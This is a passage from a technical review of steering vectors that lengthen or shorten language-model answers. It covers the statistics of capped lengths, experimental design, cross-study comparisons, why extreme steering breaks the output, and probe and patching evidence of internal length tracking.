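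Dropping the whole pair fixes the mismatch but leaves survivor bias. Prompt 5 is missing because the vector changed the answer to it more than any other, so the remaining answers are those the vector affected least. As the coefficient rises and more answers fail, the median of the remaining answers can level off or even fall while the vector's effect keeps growing.

The main figures to report for these data are the median per-prompt ratio, which is 1.2 over all five prompts, and the termination-failure rate, which rose from 0 of 5 to 1 of 5, along with the cap. Both figures are needed, because a reader who saw only the median would expect slightly longer answers and not know that one in five failed to stop before the cap. The geometric mean can go beside them as "at least 1.76", but the 1.05 should be left out. The ratio of means is a fair measure of the increase in total output, from 1,000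 tokens to 2,948, but a poor measure of the effect on a typical answer.

"At least" is correct only when all the capped answers are steered ones. If the unsteered answer hit the cap and the steered one finished, the recorded ratio is an upper limit. If both hit the cap, the recorded ratio is 1 regardless of how long the full answers would have been. If half or more of the steered answers hit the cap, the median is only a lower limit, and the failure rate is the main result.

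The Kaplan–Meier estimator is a standard tool for censored data in survival analysis. *Too much information* (2022), a study of logic-solving programs, applies it to runs that would have taken too long to finish. The estimator multiplies together the fractions of observations that outlast each successive event. In the example, 4/5 of the steered answers outlast 120 tokens, 3/4 of those outlast 180, and 2/3 of those outlast 240. The product is 2/5, which is below half, so the median is 240 tokens. If all answers have the same cap, sorting the lengths and taking the middle one gives the same result, so the estimator is useful only when caps differ. It doesn't solve the problem with the mean, which is not well defined when the largest observation is censored, as *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations* (2020) points out.

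### Deciding what counts as a failure

Studies define failure differently, so their failure rates aren't comparable. Merzouk and colleagues report the share of answers that reach 1,024 tokens. *Steering Under Compression* uses a broader definition, under which an answer fails if it has no end-of-text token within 2,048 tokens, if a detector finds the same sequence of words several times in a row, or if a repetition score exceeds 0.5. A repetition detector can also flag a legitimate multiplication table or a song with a refrain, so it should be run on the unsteered answers too. The paper's written definition doesn't mention empty answers, although these were the typical failure when the vector pushed towards brevity. A study of shortening should count them explicitly.

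A failed answer should count as missing, not as a length of zero. Bhandari and Wade recorded the median length as zero whenever every answer at a coefficient failed, then searched for the coefficient that produced a set fraction of the maximum effect. In three of their four models, the zero counted as the maximum effect, so the search selected coefficients where the output was collapsing. They fixed this by excluding every coefficient with more than 10 per cent failures. Each run had about ten prompts per coefficient, so the rule allows one failure, and ten prompts are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. If a quarter of all answers failed, a sample of ten would still contain no failures about 6 per cent of the time.

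The cap needs calibration. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same grade-school maths problems under different caps. The share of answers that hit the cap was 59 per cent at 256 tokens, 3 per cent at 512 and 0.2 per cent at 1,024. Raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased accuracy from 52 to 93 per cent, purely because the model could finish its answers. A cap that suits one dataset may not suit another. Merzouk and colleagues' limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 0.45 per cent of unsteered answers to maths test problems but 31 per cent on a set of long reasoning problems.

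Verma advises raising the cap on a separate set of prompts until almost no answer reaches it, then reporting the cap, the distribution of answer lengths, the share of answers that hit the cap and the stopping conditions. In a steering experiment, the prompts used to set the cap should also be run with the strongest lengthening coefficient, and the same cap should apply to all coefficients. If most of the answers cut off at 2,048 tokens finish when the cap is raised to 4,096, they were just long, but if they also reach the new cap, they are probably stuck in loops.

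### The same prompts and the same seeds

Prompts differ in length far more than most steering changes it. In the invented example, the unsteered answers range from 100 to 300 tokens, yet the first four ratios are identical. A comparison of the two averages has to contend with that threefold spread, and a comparison prompt by prompt doesn't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for the variance of a difference between two averages over n questions:

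variance = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

Here, the same questions draw long answers in both conditions, so the covariance is positive and pairing reduces the noise without requiring more data.

The remaining variation comes partly from randomness in sampling each answer and partly from real differences in the effect between prompts. Answering each prompt several times reduces only the sampling randomness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this randomness is usually the larger part in paired comparisons of accuracy. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference was 11 percentage points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated answers.

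As a rough calculation, suppose the logarithm of an answer's length has a standard deviation of 0.2 over repeated draws, in line with the spread that Wang, Qian and colleagues measured. With one steered and one unsteered answer to each of ten prompts, the average log ratio has a standard error of 0.2 × √2 / √10 = 0.09. A vector with no effect could therefore easily appear to make answers 16 per cent shorter or 19 per cent longer. With 100 prompts, the range narrows to about 5 or 6 per cent either way.

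Using the same random seed for the steered and unsteered answers removes some of the random variation from the comparison. The program then picks each token with the same random numbers, so the two answers stay identical until steering changes a choice. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, show that this changes only how the models' answers are paired, not the distribution of each model's answers. In their comparisons of models on three benchmarks, it cut the number of samples needed by up to 75 per cent. The reduction is probably smaller for long answers, which have more tokens in which to diverge. The program should also reset the seed for every prompt, because otherwise a longer steered answer uses more random numbers and every later prompt gets different ones in the two runs.

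Repeated answers to one prompt don't count as extra prompts, so the analysis should first average the log ratios within each prompt and then treat the prompt as the unit of analysis. Rewordings of a question should be grouped in the same way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, not individual paraphrases. It also includes a useful null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The equivalent test for steering runs the unsteered model twice with different seeds, and if the analysis finds a change in length between the two runs, the analysis is at fault.

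### Greedy or sampled answers

Luck can still affect the result under greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token. Greedy decoding follows a single path through the possible answers, and tiny rounding differences can divert it. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a second identical run changed none of 60 greedy answers, but processing prompts in batches of four changed 69 per cent of 150 answers within 128 tokens. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, the length of answers to a set of competition maths problems had an average standard deviation across the 12 set-ups of 124 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and 2,774 for a small reasoning model. With 32-bit numbers, these fell to 3 and 139.

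Greedy answers may also differ systematically from sampled ones. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found them slightly shorter for most models. Greedy decoding is also more likely to hit a length cap on repetitive text. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026), a study of speech generation, rules out this confound by reporting the rate of capped outputs under both kinds of decoding.

Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study. It is usually better to sample at the temperature people will use, with several seeds per prompt. Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend doing several sampled runs and reporting the average length with error bars, or using 32-bit numbers for a single greedy run. Either way, the batch size and hardware should be the same with and without steering.

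### Testing many coefficients

A sign-flip permutation test works well for paired lengths. If the vector had no effect, the steered and unsteered answers to a prompt would be interchangeable, so each log ratio would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. In the invented example, all five log ratios are positive. Of the 32 possible sign patterns, only all-positive and all-negative give an average that extreme, so the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. This is the smallest p-value possible with five prompts, so a test on five prompts can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

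The bootstrap gives an interval for the size of the effect. It draws N prompts with replacement, keeps each prompt's steered and unsteered answers together, recalculates the measure and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for simple averages, whose intervals can be calculated with a formula, but it is convenient for medians and ratios of means.

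A small p-value shows only that the lengths differ. Merzouk and colleagues found p-values below 0.0001 at every non-zero coefficient they tried, including those where nearly every answer reached the length cap.

They tested six coefficients at each of three layers, 18 settings in all. With 18 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 60 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.0028, and all 18 p-values fall below it.

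Even with the correction, the best setting looks better than it is. If 18 vectors had no effect on length and each was measured independently, with ten prompts per setting and the noise assumed above, the best would appear to lengthen answers by about 18 per cent on average. Measuring the chosen layer and coefficient again, on prompts not used to choose them, removes this inflation.

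## How far does steering move length?

Before answers start to break down, steering has lengthened them by about a quarter and shortened them by 12 to 93 per cent, depending on the experiment. The two studies that give figures for lengthening roughly agree, but three studies of shortening differ. Stolfo and colleagues found that answers shrink gradually, in one case to a single sentence. Bhandari and Wade found that they shrink by less than a third, and then the model writes nothing. Merzouk and colleagues got results in between, and their steering shortened answers more than it lengthened them.

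### Open-ended requests

Stolfo and colleagues built their conciseness vector from 50 requests with phrases such as "Be concise" attached, and tested it on 50 other requests that didn't mention length. They added it at layer 12 of 32 in Phi-3 Mini and used greedy decoding with a cap of 2,048 tokens.

For the film plot described earlier, coefficients of 5, 10, 20 and 40 gave length ratios of 0.70, 0.63, 0.25 and 0.07. Apart from the value at 10, the length roughly halves for every 10 units of coefficient. The shortest version, at 23 words, is still a grammatical sentence and contains the dream, the fight and the superpower that the prompt asked for.

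Stolfo and colleagues show smoothed length distributions for the 50 requests combined but give no average ratio or failure rate, so the film plot example is the only one with exact figures. It shows that a 93 per cent cut is possible, but not how often a coefficient of 40 works this well.

To make answers longer, they added their separate verbosity vector instead of subtracting the conciseness vector. On the same 50 requests, larger coefficients again had larger effects, this time making answers longer.

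Stolfo and colleagues also tested the conciseness vector in a model it didn't come from. They built the vector from the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B and added it at layer 16 of the base version, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The base model's outputs got shorter as the coefficient rose, so a model doesn't need instruction training to respond to the vector, at least in this model family.

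### Maths answers at three layers

Merzouk and colleagues used far more prompts: the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems. They steered Llama-3.1-8B along the direction of their probe for remaining length, adding the vector at every position. They sampled the answers with the same seed in every condition and stopped them at 1,024 tokens. The table gives the geometric mean of the per-prompt length ratios, with the share of answers that reached that limit in brackets.

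| Coefficient | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0.17 (0%) | 0.41 (25%) | 0.39 (0%) |
| −8 | 0.09 (0%) | 0.23 (0.2%) | 0.65 (0%) |
| −4 | 0.60 (0.6%) | 0.71 (0%) | 0.94 (0.2%) |
| 0 | 1.00 (0.5%) | 1.00 (0.5%) | 1.00 (0.5%) |
| +4 | 0.83 (0.8%) | 3.25 (67%) | 1.05 (0.7%) |
| +8 | 2.98 (83%) | 4.77 (99.9%) | 1.21 (2.1%) |
| +12 | 4.71 (100%) | 4.78 (100%) | 2.99 (58%) |

At layer 24, mean length rises consistently from 155 tokens at a coefficient of −8 to 283 at +8, compared with 227 without steering. Coefficients of −4 and +4 change length by about the same amount, but −8 shortens answers by 35 per cent while +8 lengthens them by only 21 per cent. The difference is larger than it looks, because undoing a 35 per cent cut would take a 54 per cent increase.

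Beyond that range, only lengthening fails abruptly. At +12, more than half of the answers hit the cap, so the geometric mean ratio of 2.99 mostly reflects where the cap was set. At −12, no answers hit the cap, and the ratio was 0.39, a fall of 61 per cent. The mean length fell by 51 per cent, which suggests that some answers shrank much more than others.

Merzouk and colleagues also measured how probable each steered answer was under the unsteered model, because a short answer isn't necessarily a sensible one. Converted to an average probability per token (a geometric mean), their figures give 84 per cent for unsteered answers. At layer 24, the average fell to 73 per cent at −8 and 57 per cent at −12, so the shortest answers there were noticeably unlike the model's usual writing. It was 18 per cent at layer 16 with −8, and under 1 per cent at layer 8 with −12, so the model was probably not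 writing brief solutions to the problem at those settings.

This check can't detect repetition, because a model assigns high probability to text it is repeating. At layer 8 with a coefficient of +12, every answer reached the cap, yet the average probability was 79 per cent, close to normal.

Layers 8 and 16 are erratic. Besides the reversal at layer 8 and the runaway answers at layer 16 already described, both layers give longer answers at −12 than at −8. At each layer, only −4 shortens answers without obvious breakdown, by 40 per cent at layer 8 and 29 per cent at layer 16. No setting at either layer lengthens answers without most of them hitting the cap. At all three layers, then, Llama tolerated more shortening than lengthening, though the steps of four are too coarse to rule out a usable coefficient between 0 and +4.

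Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, steered the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same problems with a different vector. They told the model to number its reasoning steps and put a marker before its final answer. In each training answer, they subtracted the activations just before the step markers from those just before the final-answer marker. The vector is the average of these differences. It points from the middle of the reasoning towards its end, so adding it should make the model finish sooner and subtracting it should keep the model reasoning.

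Sun and colleagues steered either the middle five layers or the last five. Up to a coefficient of about 0.8 in either direction, the length of the reasoning changed roughly in proportion to the coefficient. Past 0.8, the model began to repeat the same step without making progress. At coefficients up to 0.5, fewer than 1 per cent of answers did this. These coefficients can't be compared with Merzouk and colleagues', because Sun and colleagues used the raw difference and added it at five layers. But the results support the finding that Llama's maths answers can be made gradually shorter as well as longer.

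### Four models pushed until they fail

Bhandari and Wade used only about ten prompts per coefficient but covered four models. They increased the coefficient until the output collapsed. The prompts followed a fixed template with a chain-of-thought instruction. They repeated every run five times with new text pairs and new prompts, and took the median length of the answers that finished.

| Model | Coefficients with few failures | Greatest shortening | Where it occurred |
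|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6 to +8 | 30% | −6 |
| Mistral-7B | −4 to +4 | 27% | −4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −40 to +40 | 15% | −25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −200 to +200 | 12% | −160 |

When Bhandari and Wade steered further towards brevity, the models produced the end-of-text token immediately and wrote nothing, rather than giving very short answers. Bhandari and Wade call this a step function, with a shallow plateau followed by a sudden drop.

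The plateau is clearest in Qwen and Gemma. Qwen's answers were shortest at −25 and got no shorter with stronger steering, though the model still worked down to −40. The plateau is less clear in Llama and Mistral, whose answers were shortest at the last coefficient that still worked. The next coefficient tested caused too many failures. Testing values between the two might have produced shorter answers, or might have shown that the output does fail as suddenly as it appears to.

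Lengthening was more gradual. Qwen's median rose smoothly from 203 tokens to 258 at +40, an increase of 27 per cent. Past that point, the answers that finished grew longer, approaching the cap, but fewer and fewer finished, and eventually none did. Single runs at coefficients outside the range with few failures gave some large medians, counting only the answers that finished: 643 tokens for an 8-bit version of Mistral at +5, 725 for a 4-bit version of Qwen at +60, and 338 for Llama at +12.

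If we leave those out, the reliable range for lengthening isn't much larger than for shortening. Qwen's answers could grow by a factor of 1.27 or shrink by a factor of 1.18. The two directions differ more clearly in how they fail. As the coefficient for lengthening rises, answers become visibly too long before they stop finishing, which gives some warning. With shortening, a single step in the coefficient can turn a normal answer into an empty one.

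When the model was quantised to store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, the curves kept broadly the same shapes, collapsed at about the same coefficients and failed in the same two ways. The vectors also changed little, with cosine similarities to the 16-bit versions of 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits. Bhandari and Wade built a new vector from each quantised model, so they didn't test adding a full-precision vector to a quantised model. Given the high similarities, such a vector would probably behave much the same.

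### Why very large coefficients break the output

Before a language model computes its token scores, it normalises the residual stream by dividing it by its own size. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that, because of this, the token scores come to depend only on the steering vector, and no longer on the prompt, as the coefficient grows without limit.

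The two-dimensional example from earlier shows why. Suppose one prompt gives a residual stream of (2, 1) and another gives (−1, 3). Normalised to a length of 1, these are (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.32, 0.95), which point in very different directions. If the program adds 200 times the vector (0.6, 0.8) before normalising, the results are (0.60, 0.80) and (0.59, 0.81). The prompts still contribute to the total, but too little to affect the scores.

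At that extreme, the model computes the same probabilities at every step, whatever it has read or written. Under greedy decoding, the answer is empty if end-of-text is the most probable token; otherwise, the model repeats the most probable token until it reaches the cap. Sampling varies the tokens but gives similar results. For instance, if the end-of-text token had a fixed probability of 1 in 10,000, 90 per cent of answers would reach a cap of 1,024 tokens.

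In Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, reversing the sign of a very large coefficient also reverses the ranking of the tokens, because normalising the negative of a vector gives the negative of the result. If end-of-text ranks first at one extreme, it ranks last at the other, so a single vector can produce both the empty answers and the endless ones that Bhandari and Wade observed.

The theorem describes the output in the limit but not how large the coefficient must be to get there, and real failures happen well before that limit. In Bhandari and Wade's experiment, Llama's answers began to fail at coefficients about as large as the residual stream, when the prompt still makes up a good part of the total.

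Strong steering toward brevity may not end in empty answers, because some token other than end-of-text may rank first. In Merzouk and colleagues' results for layer 16, a quarter of the answers reached the length cap at a coefficient of −12. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *S3-CoT*, also saw repetition. They attached a request for long reasoning and a request for short reasoning to each GSM8K problem, computed a long-minus-short vector, and subtracted it to shorten answers. As they steered more strongly on 100 problems, answers stayed at about their normal length, then got shorter, and finally collapsed into repetitive text. One of their models was Qwen2.5-7B, which produced empty answers in Bhandari and Wade's experiment, so the kind of collapse depends on how researchers steer and not only on the model.

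Another result from Taimeskhanov and colleagues may explain some of the odd reversals. They prove that, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls as the coefficient increases. They found the same pattern in real language models steered towards concepts such as evil. If the end-of-text token behaves this way, one direction could shorten answers at a small coefficient and lengthen them at a larger one. Merzouk and colleagues saw this reversal at layer 8 in their sweep, where the ratio was 0.83 at +4 and 2.98 at +8. They didn't report the probability of the end-of-text token, so this explanation remains a guess.

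### Why the studies disagree about shortening

The three main experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| | Stolfo and colleagues | Merzouk and colleagues | Bhandari and Wade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Phi-3 Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Four models, including Llama-3.1-8B |
| Layer | 12 of 32 | 8, 16 and 24 of 32 | Halfway (16 of 32 in Llama) |
| Task | Open-ended requests | Grade-school maths | Prompts asking for a chain of thought |
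| Source of the vector | Requests with and without an instruction | Probe weights | Verbose and terse texts |
| Positions steered | All | All | Last only |
| Greatest shortening | 93% (one prompt) | 35% at layer 24, or 61% with less typical text | 12–30%, depending on the model |

The choice of model only partly explains why the results differ, because two of the studies used Llama-3.1-8B. Bhandari and Wade shortened its answers by at most 30 per cent, while Merzouk and colleagues reached 61 per cent at layer 24 without the answers running to the cap. Qwen2.5-7B's answers can also, it seems, be shortened by more than the 15 per cent Bhandari and Wade found. Du and colleagues used steered answers from this model and others as training data, and aimed to spread the length ratios as evenly as possible, eventually over the whole range from 0 to 1. That plan would make little sense if steering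 couldn't bring the ratio below 0.85. Models do still differ under identical treatment, since Bhandari and Wade's reductions range from 12 to 30 per cent. Ten prompts per run are too few to separate Gemma's 12 per cent from Qwen's 15, but the gap between Gemma and Llama is probably real.

The choice of layer explains much of the disagreement over Llama. Both studies steered it at layer 16, with similar results. Merzouk and colleagues shortened answers by 29 per cent at −4 and got very atypical text at −8, while Bhandari and Wade shortened them by 30 per cent at −6 and got mostly failures beyond that. The deeper, smoother shortening appears only at layer 24, which Bhandari and Wade didn't test. The data support this explanation best, though it rests on one model and on two points that could match by chance.

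However, steering at an earlier layer can also shorten answers a lot. Stolfo and colleagues added their vector at layer 12 of Phi-3's 32 layers and still got a one-sentence summary of a film's plot. So the choice of layer may explain why two studies of Llama differ, but not why Phi-3's answers could shrink so far.

The task is a plausible reason for that. A film plot can be a single sentence, but a maths answer needs its intermediate results, and a prompt that asks for a chain of thought works against a vector for brevity. The task doesn't limit the reduction to 30 per cent, though. Merzouk and colleagues also told the model to solve the problems step by step, and at layer 24 its answers still became 61 per cent shorter. They didn't check whether those answers were correct, so the model may have left out steps it needed. No study has tested this explanation directly by using the same vector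 on both maths problems and open-ended requests.

Vectors built from instructions may shorten answers more smoothly than vectors built from finished texts. The results of Stolfo and colleagues and of Du and colleagues fit this idea, as does the finding by Ye and colleagues that steering works best with activations recorded just before a behaviour. But Azizi and colleagues substantially shortened chains of thought with a vector built from finished texts. A single example may be enough to change length in both directions. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025), a vector built from one problem with a long and a short chain of thought made a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write either more or less on GSM8K, depending on the sign of the coefficient.

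Du and colleagues steered the same model as Bhandari and Wade, Qwen2.5-7B, but they steered ten successive layers rather than one, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of the vector's source. Ten additions at a coefficient of −0.3 can move the residual stream by up to three times the average difference between the long and short prompts. Spreading the push over many layers may itself make the change smoother. It also changes what a given coefficient means. *ThinkEdit* (2025), for example, describes steering every layer of three reasoning models and uses coefficients only from −0.08 to 0.08.

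The studies also produce brevity in different ways. Stolfo and colleagues add a vector made for conciseness, while Bhandari and Wade subtract one made for verbosity. These may not be equivalent, because a vector from "Provide a long answer" minus the plain request points from ordinary answers towards long ones, and its negative needn't point towards short ones. This can't explain everything, because Bhandari and Wade compare verbose texts directly with terse ones, so the negative of their vector does point towards terse text. Stolfo and colleagues have vectors for both directions, but they don't report the effect of subtracting either.

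The effect of the steered positions is the hardest to judge. Bhandari and Wade steered only the last position and found the smallest reduction in length. Stolfo and colleagues also steered the prompt, which could change how the model processes the request before it starts to write. These results are consistent with position mattering, but no one has changed the positions while keeping everything else the same.

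The two studies got different results when lengthening answers at layer 16 of Llama. With a coefficient of +4, 67 per cent of Merzouk and colleagues' answers reached the cap, whereas Bhandari and Wade saw few failures up to +8, with a cap twice as high. Both scaled their vectors to a norm of 1, so a larger added vector can't explain Merzouk and colleagues' failures. The difference must come from the vector's direction, the positions where it was added, the prompts or the way the program chose each token. The two studies agree closely on shortening at that layer, but that doesn't mean these choices have no effect.

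A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would use one model and test every combination of two vectors (from instructions and from texts), two layers (halfway and three-quarters of the way through), two sets of positions (all and last only) and two tasks (maths and open-ended requests), giving 16 dose-response curves. With a few hundred prompts per coefficient, small coefficient steps near the point of collapse, and separate counts of empty, repetitive and capped answers, the experiment would show which choice makes shortening gradual and which makes it fail.

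## What changes inside the model?

A steering vector might lengthen an answer by making the model less likely at each step to end it, or by changing something the model computes about how much to say. At least one large model uses a target length when the prompt sets one, but it isn't known whether verbosity vectors act on such a target.

### Stopping later or planning more

The model in the earlier example has a 1 per cent chance of stopping at every token, so its answers average 100 tokens. Lowering the score of the end-of-text token by 0.22 multiplies the odds of stopping by e^−0.22, or about 0.8. The chance of stopping falls to 0.8 per cent and the average length rises to 125 tokens, even though the vector has not changed the content.

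In a real model, the chance of stopping varies with the position in the text. The end-of-text token is very improbable in the middle of a sentence and can be almost certain after a complete answer. If its probability is 99 per cent, lowering its score by 0.22 only reduces that to 98.8 per cent. Reducing it to 50 per cent means lowering the score by 4.6, and any further text would still follow an answer that was already complete. The stopping account therefore predicts extra material at the end, such as a recap or an offer of further help. Under the planning account, the difference can appear in the first line, for instance as "five reasons" instead of "three reasons".

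Under greedy decoding, if a vector changed only the end-of-text score, the steered and unsteered models would pick the same tokens until one of them stopped, so a shortened answer would be the opening of the original. Stolfo and colleagues used greedy decoding, and in their film-plot example the shortest plot has a different storyline from the unsteered one, so the vector must have changed the scores of other tokens too. This rules out a pure stopping effect but doesn't show that the model planned a shorter answer, because a vector that favours the wording of summaries could also produce a short plot. The empty answers that Bhandari and Wade got from strong steering look more like a stopping effect, since the model chose the end-of-text token at the first step.

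*Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) describes a method that acts directly on stopping by adjusting only the scores of the stop tokens during generation. With the reported settings, the adjustment takes effect after about 380 tokens. An extra check keeps the method from ending an answer at a recognisably incomplete point, but the answer can still omit something the user requested. The method therefore adds an instruction to be concise, which encourages the model to organise its answer around a length budget from the start.

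A fall in the probability of the end-of-text token doesn't by itself support the stopping account. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026), a study of how providers could inflate answers to bill for more tokens, averages this probability over all the steps of an answer. The average fell sharply under the inflation attacks, but a prompt that inflates answers may work by changing the kind of answer the model writes. Part of the fall also follows from the greater length itself. The probabilities of stopping at each step of an answer add up to 1 on average, so doubling the length roughly halves the average probability, whatever caused the doubling.

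A vector's possible effects depend on the layer where it is added. A vector added after the last layer can only change the scores for the next token, as in the first section's toy example, because no later layer processes it. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examines vectors trained to improve reasoning. One added at the last layer mainly raised the probability of the word "To" at the start of the answer, and adding that word to each prompt reproduced much of the gain in accuracy. A vector added halfway through the model can change the end-of-text score, the content or both, so it is harder to tell which change produced its effect.

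### What probes can read

Merzouk and colleagues found that probes can predict the number of remaining tokens better than a constant guess, so the chance of stopping is not the same at every token. If it were, the expected number of remaining tokens would never change. The researchers tested 20 combinations of three models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, and seven datasets, leaving out answers that hit the cap. In all 20, a probe that read only the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, predicted total length better than guessing the median did.

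Superficial features of the question account for about half of the probe's advantage on grade-school maths with Llama-3.1-8B. Answers to the same prompt vary randomly, which sets a rough lower limit on the error of any prediction made from the prompt. The probe closed 69 per cent of the gap between the median guess's error and this limit.

Merzouk and colleagues compared two predictions of remaining length to test whether the activations gain information as the model writes. One takes the estimate from the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token written. The other comes from a probe that reads the current activations at every token. The table gives the average errors in tokens for Llama-3.1-8B.

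| Dataset | Median guess | Countdown from the prompt | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 70 | 44 | 37 |
| Competition maths | 151 | 123 | 110 |
| Multiple choice with reasoning | 172 | 123 | 124 |
| Long reasoning problems | 188 | 129 | 131 |
| Short factual questions | 61 | 61 | 50 |

Across the three models, applying the probe at every token predicted the remaining length more accurately than the countdown did, by more than one token, in 13 of the 20 combinations. In those cases, the activations carry information about remaining length that the first estimate lacked. A control probe trained on shuffled counts did barely better than the median guess, so the probe's flexibility doesn't explain its accuracy.

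The estimate can also rise partway through an answer. Merzouk and colleagues examined all 55 uses of "Wait" in Qwen3-4B's maths answers. The word typically marks a point where the model stops to reconsider. The predicted remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens at "Wait", but fell by 0.7 at positions in other answers matched for their place in the answer and the probe's accuracy. This could mean that the model's internal state reflects the extra work ahead. But "Wait" also tends to come before long stretches of text in the training data, so the probe may have learned to add tokens whenever that word appears. The test can't separate these explanations because the comparison positions weren't matched for the word itself.

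Other studies find length information in similar places. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* that activations on the prompt encode the length of the coming response, the number of reasoning steps and the option a model will choose at the end of a multiple-choice answer. *LARFT* (2026), a study of training models to follow length instructions, distinguishes an advance estimate of length from a running count by probing for the final length at the first and last generated tokens. At the last token, where the activations could reflect the length so far, the final length is readable from layer 2. At the first token, where little has been written, it becomes readable only around layer 10.

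Training a model to predict the end-of-text token may be enough to produce such a count. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained small recurrent networks on strings of nested brackets, with and without an end token. The networks trained with an end token arranged their internal states by position in the string, and the others did so much less. This tracking hurt performance on strings ten times longer than those in training, where the networks with an end token scored 0.60 to 0.68 on closing brackets correctly and the others scored 0.86 to 0.98. These networks are far simpler than current language models, but they show how learning when to stop can create a representation of length without any plan for the content.

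A probe might also predict length from information other than length itself. If the activations represent a problem as having three steps, or indicate that the last intermediate result is done, a probe can estimate how many tokens remain even if the model never computes or uses a length.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the model on one prompt, save its activations at a chosen layer and token, and paste them into a run on a second prompt. If the output moves towards what the model produces for the first prompt, the pasted activations carry information that affects the output.

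In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show that a probe can read information that has almost no effect on a model's output. They had models complete rhyming couplets and probed the activations at the line break, before the second line. In the largest model of each of three families, the probe could read the coming rhyme. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they take the rhyme directly from the first line's last word when they need it. Similarly, a probe could find an estimate of answer length at the end of a prompt even if that estimate has almost no effect on the answer.

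The best causal evidence about length comes from Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They gave Llama-3.1-70B prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". For targets up to 10 words, almost every sentence had exactly the right length. They then patched the activations at the token "-word" from a prompt with a shorter target into a run with a longer one. When they patched at layers from about 4 to 18, the model was ready to write the final word early. From layer 19 on, patching had almost no effect, so the model must already have read the target from that token by then.

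At layer 18, three attention heads, which Dunefsky and colleagues call countdown heads, read from that token. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third right at the end, and their combined output grows steadily as the target approaches. The researchers identified the heads by the size of their output and didn't disable them, so the evidence that the model uses the target is stronger than the evidence for what each head does.

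The model can also infer a target length that the prompt doesn't state. In another experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length, and the model had to continue a third. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the marks that ended the first two strings with activations from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. Signs of the same countdown also appeared in ordinary text, near the ends of tweets, in haikus and in the cells of text tables.

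The planning account is therefore right about some tasks, at least in this model. But a haiku or a table cell has a fixed length, unlike an answer to "Why is the sky blue?" Dunefsky and colleagues didn't test steering vectors or patch a target into an open-ended answer. A verbosity vector could raise an internal target, make the model's activations resemble those from earlier in the text, or bypass the countdown and directly change the probability of the end-of-text token.

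### Changing the running count

Moon and colleagues intervened on activations that track how many tokens a model has already written. They had models summarise single sentences and trained a small neural network to predict the number of tokens written so far from the activations. The output of the attention heads in the second layer gave the best predictions, explaining up to 99 per cent of the variation in Llama-2-13B. Because the network predicts only the tokens already written, this is evidence that the model keeps a running count, but not that it plans the length of its answer.

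The count is spread over many of the 5,120 numbers, or units, in that output. The best single unit explained 38 per cent of the variation when the prompt gave the exact target length, but only 11 per cent when the prompt gave no length.

Moon and colleagues then multiplied the most informative units by a constant at every output token. In one example, Llama-2-13B summarised a 22-word sentence in 7 words. Multiplying ten units by 10 shortened the summary to 6 words, and multiplying them by −10 lengthened it to 19. This fits the idea that the model finishes sooner when its count is exaggerated and continues for longer when the count is reversed. Scaling the least informative units had almost no effect, but this comparison is a fair control only if scaling either set changes the activations by a similar amount.

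Without fine-tuning, the method shortened summaries only when the prompt already contained detailed length information. It also failed in models with grouped-query attention, a design in which several attention heads share some of their computations to save memory. After fine-tuning on the summarisation task, it worked in those models too. The models also differ in other ways, so the attention design may not have caused the failures. Llama-3.1-70B has grouped-query attention, and its three countdown heads share those computations with one another, so the design doesn't prevent a model from using length information.

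### Difficulty and the length of reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought between two special tokens and then give a final answer. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that these models set the amount of reasoning in advance. They used a linear probe to predict the length of the reasoning before its first token, and the predictions had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the actual length.

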